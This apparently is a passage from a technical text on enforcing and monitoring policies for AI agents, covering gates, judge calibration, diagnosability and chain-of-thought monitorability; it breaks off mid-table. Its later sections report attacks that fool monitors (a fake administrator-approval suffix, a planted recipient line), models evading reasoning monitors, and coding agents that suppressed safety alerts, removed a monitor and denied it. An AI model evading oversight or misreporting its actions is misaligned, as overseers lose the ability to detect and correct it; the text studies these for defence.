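Schneider studied execution monitors, which watch the steps of a program and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. (These are gates in our terminology, because they act before the step takes effect.) A monitor has no information about what the program would do later or could have done instead. It must therefore evaluate each run on its own, so it cannot enforce policies about how information flows through a program, which depend on what other runs are possible. It must also stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if a later step would repair it, because the program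 might halt before that step. Finally, if it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Schneider concluded that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties.

Not every safety property is enforceable in this way. "The assistant answers each request within ten ticks" is a safety property, but a mechanism that can only block actions or terminate the assistant cannot prevent ticks or produce the answer. Basin (2012) refines Schneider's setting by separating actions that the mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. To enforce the ban on sending after revocation, the gate needs to prevent only sends, not revocations or ticks.

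Compliance alone is also too weak a requirement for an enforcement mechanism, because a gate that refuses every email from the start would enforce the ban perfectly. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), therefore require a mechanism to be both sound, meaning that whatever it lets through satisfies the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves any run that would have satisfied the policy anyway.

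### Ray's theorem

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents whose tool calls are irreversible. A gate receives the actions that have taken effect so far and one proposed action, then allows the proposed action, blocks it or substitutes another. A prefix is good for a policy P if at least one of its continuations satisfies P. Ray's theorem is that a gate can enforce a non-empty policy P soundly and transparently if and only if P is a safety property and the gate's kind of program can recognise the good prefixes of P.

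To prove one direction, suppose P is a safety property and we have a program that recognises its good prefixes. We build a gate that runs this program on the log extended by the proposed action and blocks the action if the extended log is not good. The empty log is good because P is not empty, and every action the gate allows keeps the log good. The gate is therefore sound, because every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, so a trace with only good prefixes satisfies P. It is also transparent, because a trace that satisfies P has only good prefixes, so the gate blocks none of its actions.

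For the other direction, suppose a gate is sound and transparent for P, and let x be any trace with only good prefixes. Suppose the assistant proposes the events of x in order. For each n, some trace z that satisfies P has the same first n events as x. If the assistant had proposed z, the gate would have allowed all n of them, by transparency. The gate's decision on the nth event depends only on that event and the log before it, which are the same for x and z, so it also allows the nth event of x. All of x therefore takes effect, and by soundness x satisfies P. So any trace that violates P has a bad prefix, which makes P a safety property.

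The gate also serves as the recogniser. We propose the events of a finite sequence to it in order and accept the sequence if the gate allows them all. Because the gate is transparent, it must allow every good prefix, and because it is sound, it must refuse the event that first makes a sequence bad.

The argument works only if soundness means that the resulting trace satisfies P, and under that definition the theorem holds. Ray's formal definition is weaker and requires only that no bad prefix takes effect. Under it, a gate that allows everything would count as enforcing any policy that has no bad prefixes, and the theorem would fail.

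Ray also shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties, even if it can make random decisions or substitute one action for another. For gates that may run any program, the condition on good prefixes is that some program can decide which prefixes are good. Some safety properties fail this condition, such as the rule that if the assistant first sends after n ticks, program n must never halt. A monitor can eventually detect every violation by running program n after the send and raising an alarm if it halts. A gate would have to determine before the send whether program n ever halts, which no program can do for every n.

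### Payments that need a confirmation

Suppose the log has separate events *pay* and *confirm*, and the policy is that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The trace "pay, tick, tick, …" violates this policy but has no bad prefix, because a confirmation could still arrive after any number of ticks. The policy is therefore not a safety property, and by Ray's theorem no gate enforces it. This also follows directly, because a gate must either block the payment, which interferes with the compliant run "pay, confirm, tick, tick, …", or allow it, in which case the gate cannot undo the payment if the confirmation never comes.

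A mechanism with more power over the program can enforce this policy. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) introduced automata that can suppress a program's actions and insert new ones, as well as terminate the program. Here the automaton would hold back the payment and whatever the program does next until the program produces the confirmation, then release everything in the original order. If no confirmation comes, the payment never goes out.

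Ligatti and colleagues showed in 2005 that edit automata can enforce every reasonable infinite renewal property. An infinite run satisfies an infinite renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. In our example, a finite log satisfies the policy when every payment in it has been confirmed. Infinite renewal properties include every safety property, some liveness properties, and some properties that are neither.

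Whether this helps with a real payment depends on what the confirmation is. If it is the bank's receipt, holding back the payment means the receipt never arrives. If it is a click by the user, the click could come before the payment. The policy would then be "no payment without an earlier confirmation", a safety property that an ordinary gate can enforce.

### A spending cap

Two states are not enough for every safety policy. One of Ray's examples is a cap on the total that an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. With a cap of €500, a gate would handle five proposals as follows:

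| Proposed payment | Recipient's total that day | Decision | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, €300 to Alice | €0 | allow | €300 |
| Monday, €400 to Bob | €0 | allow | €400 |
| Monday, €250 to Alice | €300 | block | €300 |
| Monday, €200 to Alice | €300 | allow | €500 |
| Tuesday, €250 to Alice | €0 | allow | €250 |

The blocked payment doesn't count towards Alice's total, because the gate adds up only payments that took effect. A log is a good prefix exactly when no total in it exceeds the cap, since the assistant can always comply from then on by paying nothing more. To recognise good prefixes, the gate therefore needs one counter for each pair of recipient and day, and a reliable clock.

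The gate also has to detect when two payments have the same recipient, even if the account numbers differ. If Alice has two accounts and the gate keeps a total for each account number, the assistant can pay her €1,000 in a day.

### Checking a policy before using it

Someone who writes a policy may want to know whether it can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every policy with two counters that its rules can raise, lower and test for zero. The proof uses Minsky machines, simple computers whose only memory is two such counters. No program can decide which of these machines halt. For any such machine, we can write a policy that carries out one of the machine's instructions each time the assistant acts and treats reaching the halt instruction as a violation. This policy forbids something if and only if the machine halts. A gate can still enforce the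 policy, because it only has to carry out the next instruction at each action.

The question becomes decidable if counters only go up, rules compare counters only with fixed numbers, and the rules for one recipient don't refer to another's counters. Many practical policies meet these restrictions. Under a cap of €500, all totals above €500 have the same effect, so with whole-euro amounts an analysis needs to distinguish only 502 values (€0 to €500, and anything higher). It also needs to consider only one recipient, because a log that exceeds the cap for one recipient still exceeds it after we delete the payments to everyone else. The remaining search is in PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the policy, although the time may grow exponentially.

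These restrictions allow the spending cap, the ban on sending after revocation, and rules that require a login before access to data. They exclude "sends never outnumber approvals", which compares two counters. A gate can still enforce that rule by storing the number of approvals minus the number of sends.

### Rule enforcement on language-model agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language and a gate for agents that run on language models. Each rule specifies a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. The response may be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a fixed action or have the model reconsider. For example, one rule requires the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family.

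In one test, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). The rate rises to 91% without two categories in which the programs did not contain the flaw in question. Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. They had written the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks, so this test shows little about risks that nobody anticipated. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a sample of the cases, its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest.

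*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Before each call, a logic solver checks whether the calls so far, together with the proposed one, have some continuation that satisfies all the rules. This is the test for a good prefix. If the call fails the check, the model has to generate another. The solver has two minutes for each check, and a call passes only if the solver finds a compliant continuation. A timeout can therefore block a compliant call, which makes the gate less transparent, but it does not make the gate less sound.

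Agent-C also accepts rules such as "after opening a file, close it", which no single call violates. It checks these rules when the model tries to end the session. If a file is still open, the session ends with an error, so the guarantee covers only sessions that end normally. As with payments and confirmations, the gate cannot make the missing event happen.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all the rules in 93% of the shop tasks and 70% of the airline tasks. With Agent-C, every model followed them in every task. The design guarantees this result if the code is correct, because the test used the same policies that the gate enforced.

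Kamath and colleagues wrote the same policies in AgentSpec's language, and the open model Qwen3-32B then complied with them in only 84% of the shop tasks. They point out that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the stored data behind a tool, such as who owns an order. The condition on good prefixes in Ray's theorem implies that a gate can enforce only distinctions that its rules can express.

### The cost in completed tasks

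A transparent gate never interferes with a compliant run, but it may still change how many tasks an agent completes. The published results point in different directions:

| Test | Completed without the gate | Completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, safe household tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
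| Agent-C, GPT-5, shop | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Ray, a small language model as the judge | 25.4% | 18.0% |

In the household tests, the loss of about four percentage points came with an end to hazardous actions in all ten categories that Wang and colleagues tried. Ray's gate, which relied on a fallible classifier for its labels, reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. The gains with Agent-C are harder to interpret because Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent broke no rule, so a gate can raise the score just by preventing violations. The gate also increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

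*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a much worse result than Agent-C's. In one study on τ-bench, a mechanism blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study. Agent-C may have done better partly because it covers more of the unsafe routes. A sound gate would block every route that violated the policy, so the agent would have to find a compliant one or give up.

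### What a log has to contain

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested monitors instead of gates. They replayed recorded agent runs from existing security benchmarks through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules about time and data. Their five general rules required approval before risky kinds of action, such as deleting files or transferring money. On runs of GPT-4o from the benchmark AgentDojo, the monitor raised an alarm in 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of 123 runs without an attack.

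Most of these false alarms occur because the records lack approvals. In AgentDojo, the agent receives one instruction and then works alone, so none of the logs contains an approval. A rule against risky actions without approval therefore flags every risky action. In τ-bench, users converse with the agent, and 52.5% of the runs contain an approval before the agent changes any data.

More specific rules did better when the logs contained the necessary details. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against all unapproved transfers raised an alarm in 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. A rule against transfers to recipients who had not appeared in earlier account data raised an alarm in 70.0% of successful attacks and 24.0% of harmless runs.

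In 52.4% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it came only at that call. In that 17.7%, a monitor that reads the log after the call has run would be too late. A gate using the same rule could still block the call, though the replay cannot show what the agent would have tried next.

### Complete interception and correct labels

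The proof that no email leaves after a revocation assumes that every email passes through the gate. AgentSpec intercepts actions at particular points in the program that runs the agent. If an allowed action starts a script that sends emails itself, those emails bypass the gate. The gate must also receive the revocation promptly and store it. If it restarts in the "access" state, the assistant can send again.

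Enforcing a spending cap requires interception to cover everything that contributes to the total. Two copies of the assistant, each behind its own gate, could each pay Alice €500 on the same day. Kamath and colleagues state a related assumption, that no other process changes the data Agent-C's rules depend on while Agent-C runs.

The gate also needs correct labels. Ray's theorem assumes the labels are correct, but Kekatos and colleagues found that they can easily be wrong. Their software recognised approvals by searching for strings such as "ack", which also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. After they corrected this error and a similar one, the detection rate rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. In a gate, the same mistake could let a forbidden action through.

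Attackers can also cause false labels. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the text the agent had read, formatted to make the attacker's account look like a known recipient. This removed the alarm in 94% of the banking runs that the monitor had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to accept only recipients returned by a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked, and the monitor detected as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still deceive the monitor.

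Even with accurate data, someone has to decide which actions count as a *send*. Before losing access, the assistant might set up a rule that forwards all incoming mail to an outside address. The mail server would then keep forwarding messages after the revocation, without further action by the assistant. If the gate labels only direct calls to the email tool as sends, its log will show no violation. To prevent this, the gate could require approval to create a forwarding rule, and the revocation procedure could delete any existing ones.

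## An assistant that must not email personal data

One of Ray's example policies forbids the assistant to email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. To express it, we split *send* into two events. A *leak* is an email that contains personal data and goes to an unapproved recipient, and a *clean send* is any other email. The policy is then one sequent for each sequence s:

P(s leak) ⊢ ⊥

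The policy has the same form as the ban on sending after revocation, so it is refutable, and a gate could enforce it by blocking every proposed *leak*.

The hard part is recognising a leak. A program can check whether an address is on a list, but it has no such check for whether "the patient in room 12 is doing better" identifies someone. A person or a classifier has to judge, and either may be wrong. We can validly infer "the assistant broke the policy" from the observation "this email is a leak", but the inference adds no evidence for the observation, so the conclusion can be false if the label is wrong. A gate that relies on a fallible judge guarantees only that the assistant sends no email the judge flags.

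### Misses and false blocks

Ray's judge scores each proposed action, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of violating actions that the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant actions that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a monitor that the company runs on its customers' agents, warns of both kinds of error.

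Suppose a judge has only three scores, distributed as follows:

| Score | Share of leaks | Share of compliant emails |
|---|---|---|
| high | 70% | 5% |
| medium | 25% | 25% |
| low | 5% | 70% |

If the gate blocks only high scores, it misses 30% of leaks and blocks 5% of compliant emails. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses 5% of leaks and blocks 30% of compliant emails. To get a miss rate of exactly 10%, it can block every high score and a random four-fifths of the medium ones, which gives a false-block rate of 5% + 20% = 25%.

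No other rule based on these scores has a lower false-block rate at 10% misses. Among high scores, stopping one more percentage point of the leaks means blocking a fourteenth of a percentage point of the compliant emails. This rises to one percentage point among medium scores and fourteen among low scores. The best rule therefore blocks the highest-scoring emails first and works down until it reaches the permitted miss rate. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933, and Ray applies it to gates. For each miss rate, the result gives the lowest false-block rate that any rule can attain with the same information, even by combining or reprocessing it. In our example, a gate with no misses has to block everything, because some leaks get low scores.

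The scores of Ray's simulated judge follow two bell curves, with violations centred 2.5 standard deviations above compliant actions. At a miss rate of 5%, the lowest possible false-block rate is about 20%, and at 1% it is about 43%. Repeated attempts make the trade-off worse. If an assistant attempts twenty leaks and the judge's errors are independent, a 5% miss rate lets at least one leak through with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reducing this probability to 5% requires a miss rate of about 0.26%, and the gate then blocks about 62% of compliant emails.

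When leaks are rare, most flagged emails are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 emails are leaks, and the gate blocks every email with a high or medium score in the table. It stops 95 leaks and 29,970 compliant emails, so only about one in 316 blocked emails is a leak. A monitor that output "violated" for every blocked email would nearly always be wrong.

### The conformal certificate

The best rule depends on how the scores are distributed, which nobody knows exactly. Conformal calibration instead sets the threshold from examples. Suppose people have labelled 99 emails as leaks, the judge has scored them, and we want to miss at most 5% of leaks. We set the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores. The next leak gets through only if its score is below the threshold, which would put it among the five lowest of all 100. If the new leak and the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every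 ordering of them is equally likely, this happens with probability at most 5%, however poor the judge is.

This guarantee is marginal, meaning the 5% is an average over both the choice of examples and the next leak. If no two scores are equal, about one in ten sets of 99 examples gives a threshold that misses more than 8% of leaks. The guarantee also averages over kinds of leak, so if 4% of leaks are medical notes, the gate could miss all of them and still meet the target.

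For n examples, a target δ and up to H actions in an episode, Ray sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌊(n + 1)δ/H⌋.

We divide by H because the probability that at least one of H actions goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If k is zero, the gate blocks everything, so the assistant cannot send any email. This still satisfies the certificate, which limits only misses. For a target of 5%, avoiding this takes at least 19 examples if an episode has one action, and 399 if it has twenty. Calibrating on whole episodes removes the factor H but requires the episodes to be exchangeable.

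An attacker can break exchangeability by changing the text the judge reads. Ray ended each of 35 attack instructions with a 16-token suffix claiming an administrator's approval. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three were inconclusive.

### Twenty-three judges

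Ray compared 23 judges, including small open models, frontier models and dedicated safety classifiers, on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray measured each judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random attack above a random ordinary task, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge.

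The AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not consistently do better. Ray used Gemma 2 9B, which had an AUC of 0.813, as the reference. After correction for 22 comparisons, no judge was demonstrably better than Gemma, and only Llama 3.1 8B was demonstrably worse, under just one of the two correction methods. The judges may still differ, because the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.10 or more in a typical comparison.

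Ray also calibrated each judge on half of the data and tested it on the other half. At a target of 5%, every judge's gate blocked everything, because calibration required 19 attacks and half of the 35 is at most 18. At 10%, Gemma's gate missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary tasks. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of attacks, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the data do not establish that it met the target.

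These results may understate what a judge can do with a full log, because the AgentDojo test showed the judges only an instruction, without its source. The same instruction may be legitimate from the user but an attack from a web page. On a separate set of 60 tool calls written for the purpose, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separated leaks of personal data from compliant emails with an AUC of 0.98.

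To test whether judges use the source of an instruction, Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user, and the other, unauthorised call followed an instruction from a tool's output. The Qwen 7B judge gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 116 pairs. The 3B version did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108. More information cannot make the best possible rule worse, but a particular judge may fail to use that information.

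### How blocking changes later proposals

A judge's error rates on stored logs do not determine how well a gate will work, because an agent may react to being blocked. Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically without a gate. Each starts by proposing an action that violates the policy with probability q. If the gate allows that action, the next one is always compliant. If the gate blocks it, one system then proposes a compliant action, while the other proposes an action that violates the policy with probability p. The judge gives every action the same score.

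To prevent every violation, a gate must block the first action in both systems, which blocks an average of 1 − q compliant actions per episode. In the second system it must also block the new proposal, which adds 1 − p to that average. If p and q are both one half, the gate blocks an average of 0.5 compliant actions per episode in the first system and 1 in the second. Logs recorded without a gate contain no reactions to blocking, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two systems, however many logs there are.

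A gate may also need a record of what it blocked. In another of Ray's examples, every second proposal gets the same score, but it has a 60% chance of being a violation after a blocked high score and a 2% chance after a blocked low one. With the risk per episode limited to 5%, the best gate with a full memory blocks an average of 0.55 compliant actions per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and step.

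Ray therefore also ran an agent on AgentDojo with the gate in place. The drop from 45 to 4 successful attacks mentioned earlier came from the 3B judge, which blocked most of what the agent proposed:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks in 949 runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Qwen 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Qwen 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

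The reduction with the 7B judge was not statistically significant. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the 3B judge's gate reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. On the banking tasks, the strictest gate using Gemma, the reference in the comparison of 23 judges, blocked 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 in 144 runs. The judges cannot be ranked from these results because the gates blocked very different shares of calls.

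Ray then repeated the 389 runs from the three groups of tasks in which attacks could succeed. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Some of these successes may be due to chance, because even without a gate the number of successful attacks on these tasks fell from 45 to 38 between runs.

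### Faults the monitor cannot see

In the cases so far, the judge has received the email, but a leak inside an encrypted attachment may leave no visible sign. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, analyses hidden events in terms of what an observer knows. The observer knows that an error has occurred if it has occurred in every possible run of the system that fits the observations so far.

In four of Bollig's example systems, the observer can see the signals p and r but not the error. A run without an error shows p forever in all four. The systems differ in what the observer sees when an error occurs:

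| System | Visible signals in a run with an error | When the observer knows |
|---|---|---|
| prompt sign | p at the error and once more, then r forever | two steps after the error |
| gap | no signal at the error, p at all other steps | at once |
| late sign | p for any finite time after the error, then r forever | eventually, with no limit on the delay |
| no sign | p forever | never |

A system is diagnosable if the observer always learns of an error within some fixed number of steps D. The prompt-sign and gap systems are diagnosable. The late-sign system meets only a weaker definition, which sets no limit on the delay, and the no-sign system meets neither definition.

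For the encrypted attachment, suppose the mail provider scans attachments and sends a notice two minutes after every leak, and at no other time. The monitor can then infer the leak from the notice. If the provider never sends notices, a run with a leak and a run without one can produce the same visible log forever.

In topological terms, hidden events make the basic open sets larger. A visible record v stands for every possible run whose visible part begins with v. In the no-sign system, each of these sets contains a run without an error, so no record confirms "an error occurred", although a complete log would. In the prompt-sign system, the first r confirms it only if we assume that nothing except an error leads to r. This assumption is a sequent about the system, and it would be false if routine maintenance also produced r.

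A system is not diagnosable within D steps if a run with an error and a run without one look the same until D steps after the error. A program can search a finite model of the system for such a pair in polynomial time. Bollig also proves that an observer who can detect every error within D steps can confirm that no error had occurred as of D steps ago. In the prompt-sign system, an observer who has seen only p for ten steps knows that the first eight contained no error. In the late-sign system, an observer who has seen only p, for however many steps, cannot rule out an earlier error.

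Opacity requires the opposite, that the observer never knows a secret event has occurred. The no-sign system is opaque if the hidden event is the secret. A system can also be neither diagnosable nor opaque, for example if an error is sometimes followed by r and sometimes only by p. Checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, which makes it harder than checking diagnosability within D steps.

A company may want a log that lets its auditor detect leaks without revealing to the auditor that an employee wrote to a clinic. Removing the text and addresses of emails from the log protects the employee, but it can also prevent the auditor from detecting a leak.

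### Written reasoning and activations as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and engineers with access to a model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Each of these channels adds atoms to the theory, such as "the reasoning mentions the customer's address". But an auditor may want to confirm that the model used the address in choosing its answer. To judge this from the reasoning, the auditor must assume that the reasoning mentions the address only if the model used it, since otherwise a mention would not prove use. The auditor must also assume that the reasoning mentions the address whenever the model used it, since otherwise some uses would leave no evidence in the text.

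*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls a reasoning step faithful if its content reflects the computation that produces the output. An unfaithful channel can still help to detect a behaviour if the two are reliably correlated, as r is with an error in the prompt-sign system. Without some reliable link between the channel and the computation, an observer who reads the channel can confirm more about the text but nothing more about the computation.

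Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much the reasoning text adds. Twelve open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions that came with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. Young examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint:

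| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| reasoning only | 55.4% |
| answer only | 0.5% |
| neither | 11.8% |

Access to the reasoning therefore raised the share of cases with some mention of the hint from about 33% to 88%. The share with a mention only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. These figures measure faithfulness only roughly, because a keyword search misses paraphrases and counts words such as "source" or "pattern" even when they are unrelated to the hint. Some models may also have reached the wrong answer without the hint's influence.

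A model's reasoning text may become less informative when the model tries to hide something. OpenAI reported in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mainly in tests where they were told to.

Activations are closer to the computation, but they still need interpretation. Li and colleagues recorded the activations of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as it reread its own analyses of 200 pieces of code. Classifiers trained on these activations detected whether an analysis contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.98. Classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the activations added no demonstrable information about these steps. Suppressing the activation pattern associated with identifying a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59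 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns, which is some evidence of a causal link.

A judge can fail even when it has the relevant information. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the DeepSeek model's reasoning, its answer and the reference answer, and asked the jury to rate each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury's rating matched the human rating in 42% of cases. Rating every analysis "correct" would have matched the human rating in 53%.

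### When the agent can change the record

These inferences all assume that the assistant cannot interfere with the record. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that a researcher had told one agent not to post in Slack, and the agent treated this as a reason to suppress safety alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert. The other agent removed a monitor while copying code from another project, then denied doing so. OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation for either case.

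An alert channel may be empty because nothing went wrong or because an agent suppressed the alerts, as in the no-sign system. If the monitor also sent an "all clear" every minute, the channel would be more like the gap system, because suppressing the messages would leave a visible gap. This works only if the agent cannot forge the messages and someone checks for missing ones. OpenAI has since told the automatic reviewer of its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to terminate workloads whose monitoring is inadequate.

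## An assistant that must answer every request

Suppose the assistant must eventually answer every request. As before, any later answer counts as a response to a request, so one answer can cover several requests. A log can confirm that the assistant answered a particular request, but no finite log can confirm or refute the whole requirement.

### One request and every request

The log "request, tick, answer" confirms that the assistant answered its first request, whatever happens later. If the assistant never answers, no log can prove this, because the answer may still come. The requirement to answer the first request is therefore confirmable but not refutable, as long as a run without requests counts as a failure. If such a run counts as a success, no log can confirm that success, but a log can still confirm success when the assistant answers the first request.

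No finite log can confirm or refute the requirement to answer every request. Any finite log can continue with an answer and then ticks forever, which satisfies the requirement, or with a request and then ticks forever, which violates it. Every trace therefore lies on the boundary. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give almost the same proof in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* and conclude that no monitor can be useful for such a requirement.

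The difference arises because the requirement to answer every request is an infinite conjunction. For each n, it includes the statement "event n is not a request, or an answer comes after it", which is confirmable on its own. A log that contains a million requests and ends with an answer confirms this statement for every event so far, but the assistant may still ignore the next request.

### Splitting a property into safety and liveness

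Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To see why, let S be the set of traces that have no bad prefix for a given property P. S is a safety property, because any trace outside S has a bad prefix, and every other continuation of that prefix is also outside S. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside S. Since S contains all of P, the traces in both S and L are exactly those in P.

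We must still show that L is a liveness property, which means that every finite log u has a continuation in L. If u has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, u is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

A log is a bad prefix for the property "approve occurs and send never occurs" exactly when it contains a send, because any other log can continue with an approval and then ticks forever. The safety part S is therefore "send never occurs". The liveness part L contains the traces that satisfy the whole property and all traces with a send, which together are the traces in which an approve or a send occurs.

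| Events in the run | Safety part | Liveness part | Whole property | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an approve but no send | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | none |
| neither | satisfied | violated | violated | none |
| a send | violated | satisfied | violated | "violated" |

We could also use "approve occurs" as the liveness part, since its intersection with "send never occurs" is the same property. The theorem's construction gives the weakest liveness property that works with S. Any run that breaks the safety part satisfies this liveness property.

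For the requirement to answer every request, no log is a bad prefix. S then contains every trace, and L is the requirement itself.

Amjad and colleagues first show that every property is the union of its interior, which is confirmable, and a property that no log can confirm. They then take complements to get Alpern and Schneider's theorem. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle.

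Alpern and Schneider proved a second, stranger result, that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties if there are at least two kinds of event. For example, "the assistant never sends" is the intersection of these two:

- the assistant never sends, or from some point on the log contains only ticks;
- the assistant never sends, or from some point on the log contains only requests.

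No trace can end in both ways, so a trace that satisfies both clauses contains no send. But no log refutes either clause alone, because any log can continue with ticks forever or with requests forever. If a company checked each clause with a separate monitor, neither monitor could ever report a violation, even though a single send violates the two clauses together. To find out what a log can refute, we have to examine the whole policy as well as its clauses.

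### When a verdict is still possible

Running a monitor wastes computing resources once no verdict is possible. For this reason, in 2006 Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks introduced monitorability, the condition that every finite log can still lead to a final verdict.

Diekert and Leucker (2014), in *Topology, monitorable properties and runtime verification*, give a topological definition: a property is monitorable if its boundary has empty interior. This is equivalent to requiring that every log can still lead to a verdict. The runs that begin with a log u form the basic open set [u]. If no continuation of u leads to a verdict, the boundary contains all of [u], so its interior is not empty. If every log has a continuation that leads to a verdict, each [u] contains a run outside the boundary, so the interior is empty.

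The boundary of "approve occurs and send never occurs" is the set of runs without a send. Every log can continue with a send, so this set contains no [u], and the property is monitorable. Yet a run never gets a verdict if it complies or if it fails only because approve never occurs. The boundary of the requirement to answer every request is the set of all runs, so that requirement is not monitorable.

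Researchers disagree about whether a property like the approve–send one should count as monitorable. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues discuss a property of the same form, "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". It is monitorable by Pnueli and Zaks's definition but not by several others, which accept only safety properties. Aceto and colleagues suggest treating monitorability as a scale, where fewer properties qualify at levels that require stronger guarantees from the monitor. The table applies four of their levels to three properties. The middle property is "the first event is an approve, or the assistant answers every request".

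| Guarantee | Approve–send | Approve first, or answer every request | Answer every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor never gives a wrong verdict | yes | yes | yes |
| Some log leads to a verdict | yes | yes | no |
| Every log can still lead to a verdict | yes | no | no |
| The monitor detects all violations, or confirms all compliant runs | no | no | no |

A monitor that never outputs a verdict is enough for the first row. Aceto and colleagues point out that people have read Pnueli and Zaks's definition as either the second row or the third. The third is more convenient for policies with several clauses, because combining properties with "and", "or" and "not" always preserves it but doesn't always preserve the second. For example, suppose a policy uses "and" to join the middle property to "the first event is not an approve, or the assistant answers every request". Each clause gets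 a verdict on some logs, but the whole policy is equivalent to requiring the assistant to answer every request, which gets no verdict on any log.

Even when a property belongs in the third row, a monitor may check little of it. The property "the assistant answers every request and never sends" is monitorable because every log can continue with a send, but its monitor detects only sends and never an ignored request. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) gives a more extreme case. If a specification requires, among other things, that a log contain only printable characters, it counts as monitorable even though a monitor can wait for one of the 33 non-printable characters in 7-bit ASCII and ignore everything else.

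### Recognising a monitorable property

*The complexity of being monitorable* illustrates the definition with four sets of finite strings. Each string is a complete run, but an observer who has read it cannot tell that the run has ended. If the symbols are requests and answers, the four properties are:

| Property of the run | Topological description | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|
| It contains a request | open | yes |
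| It contains only answers | closed | yes |
| It consists of some number of requests, then equally many answers | nowhere dense | yes |
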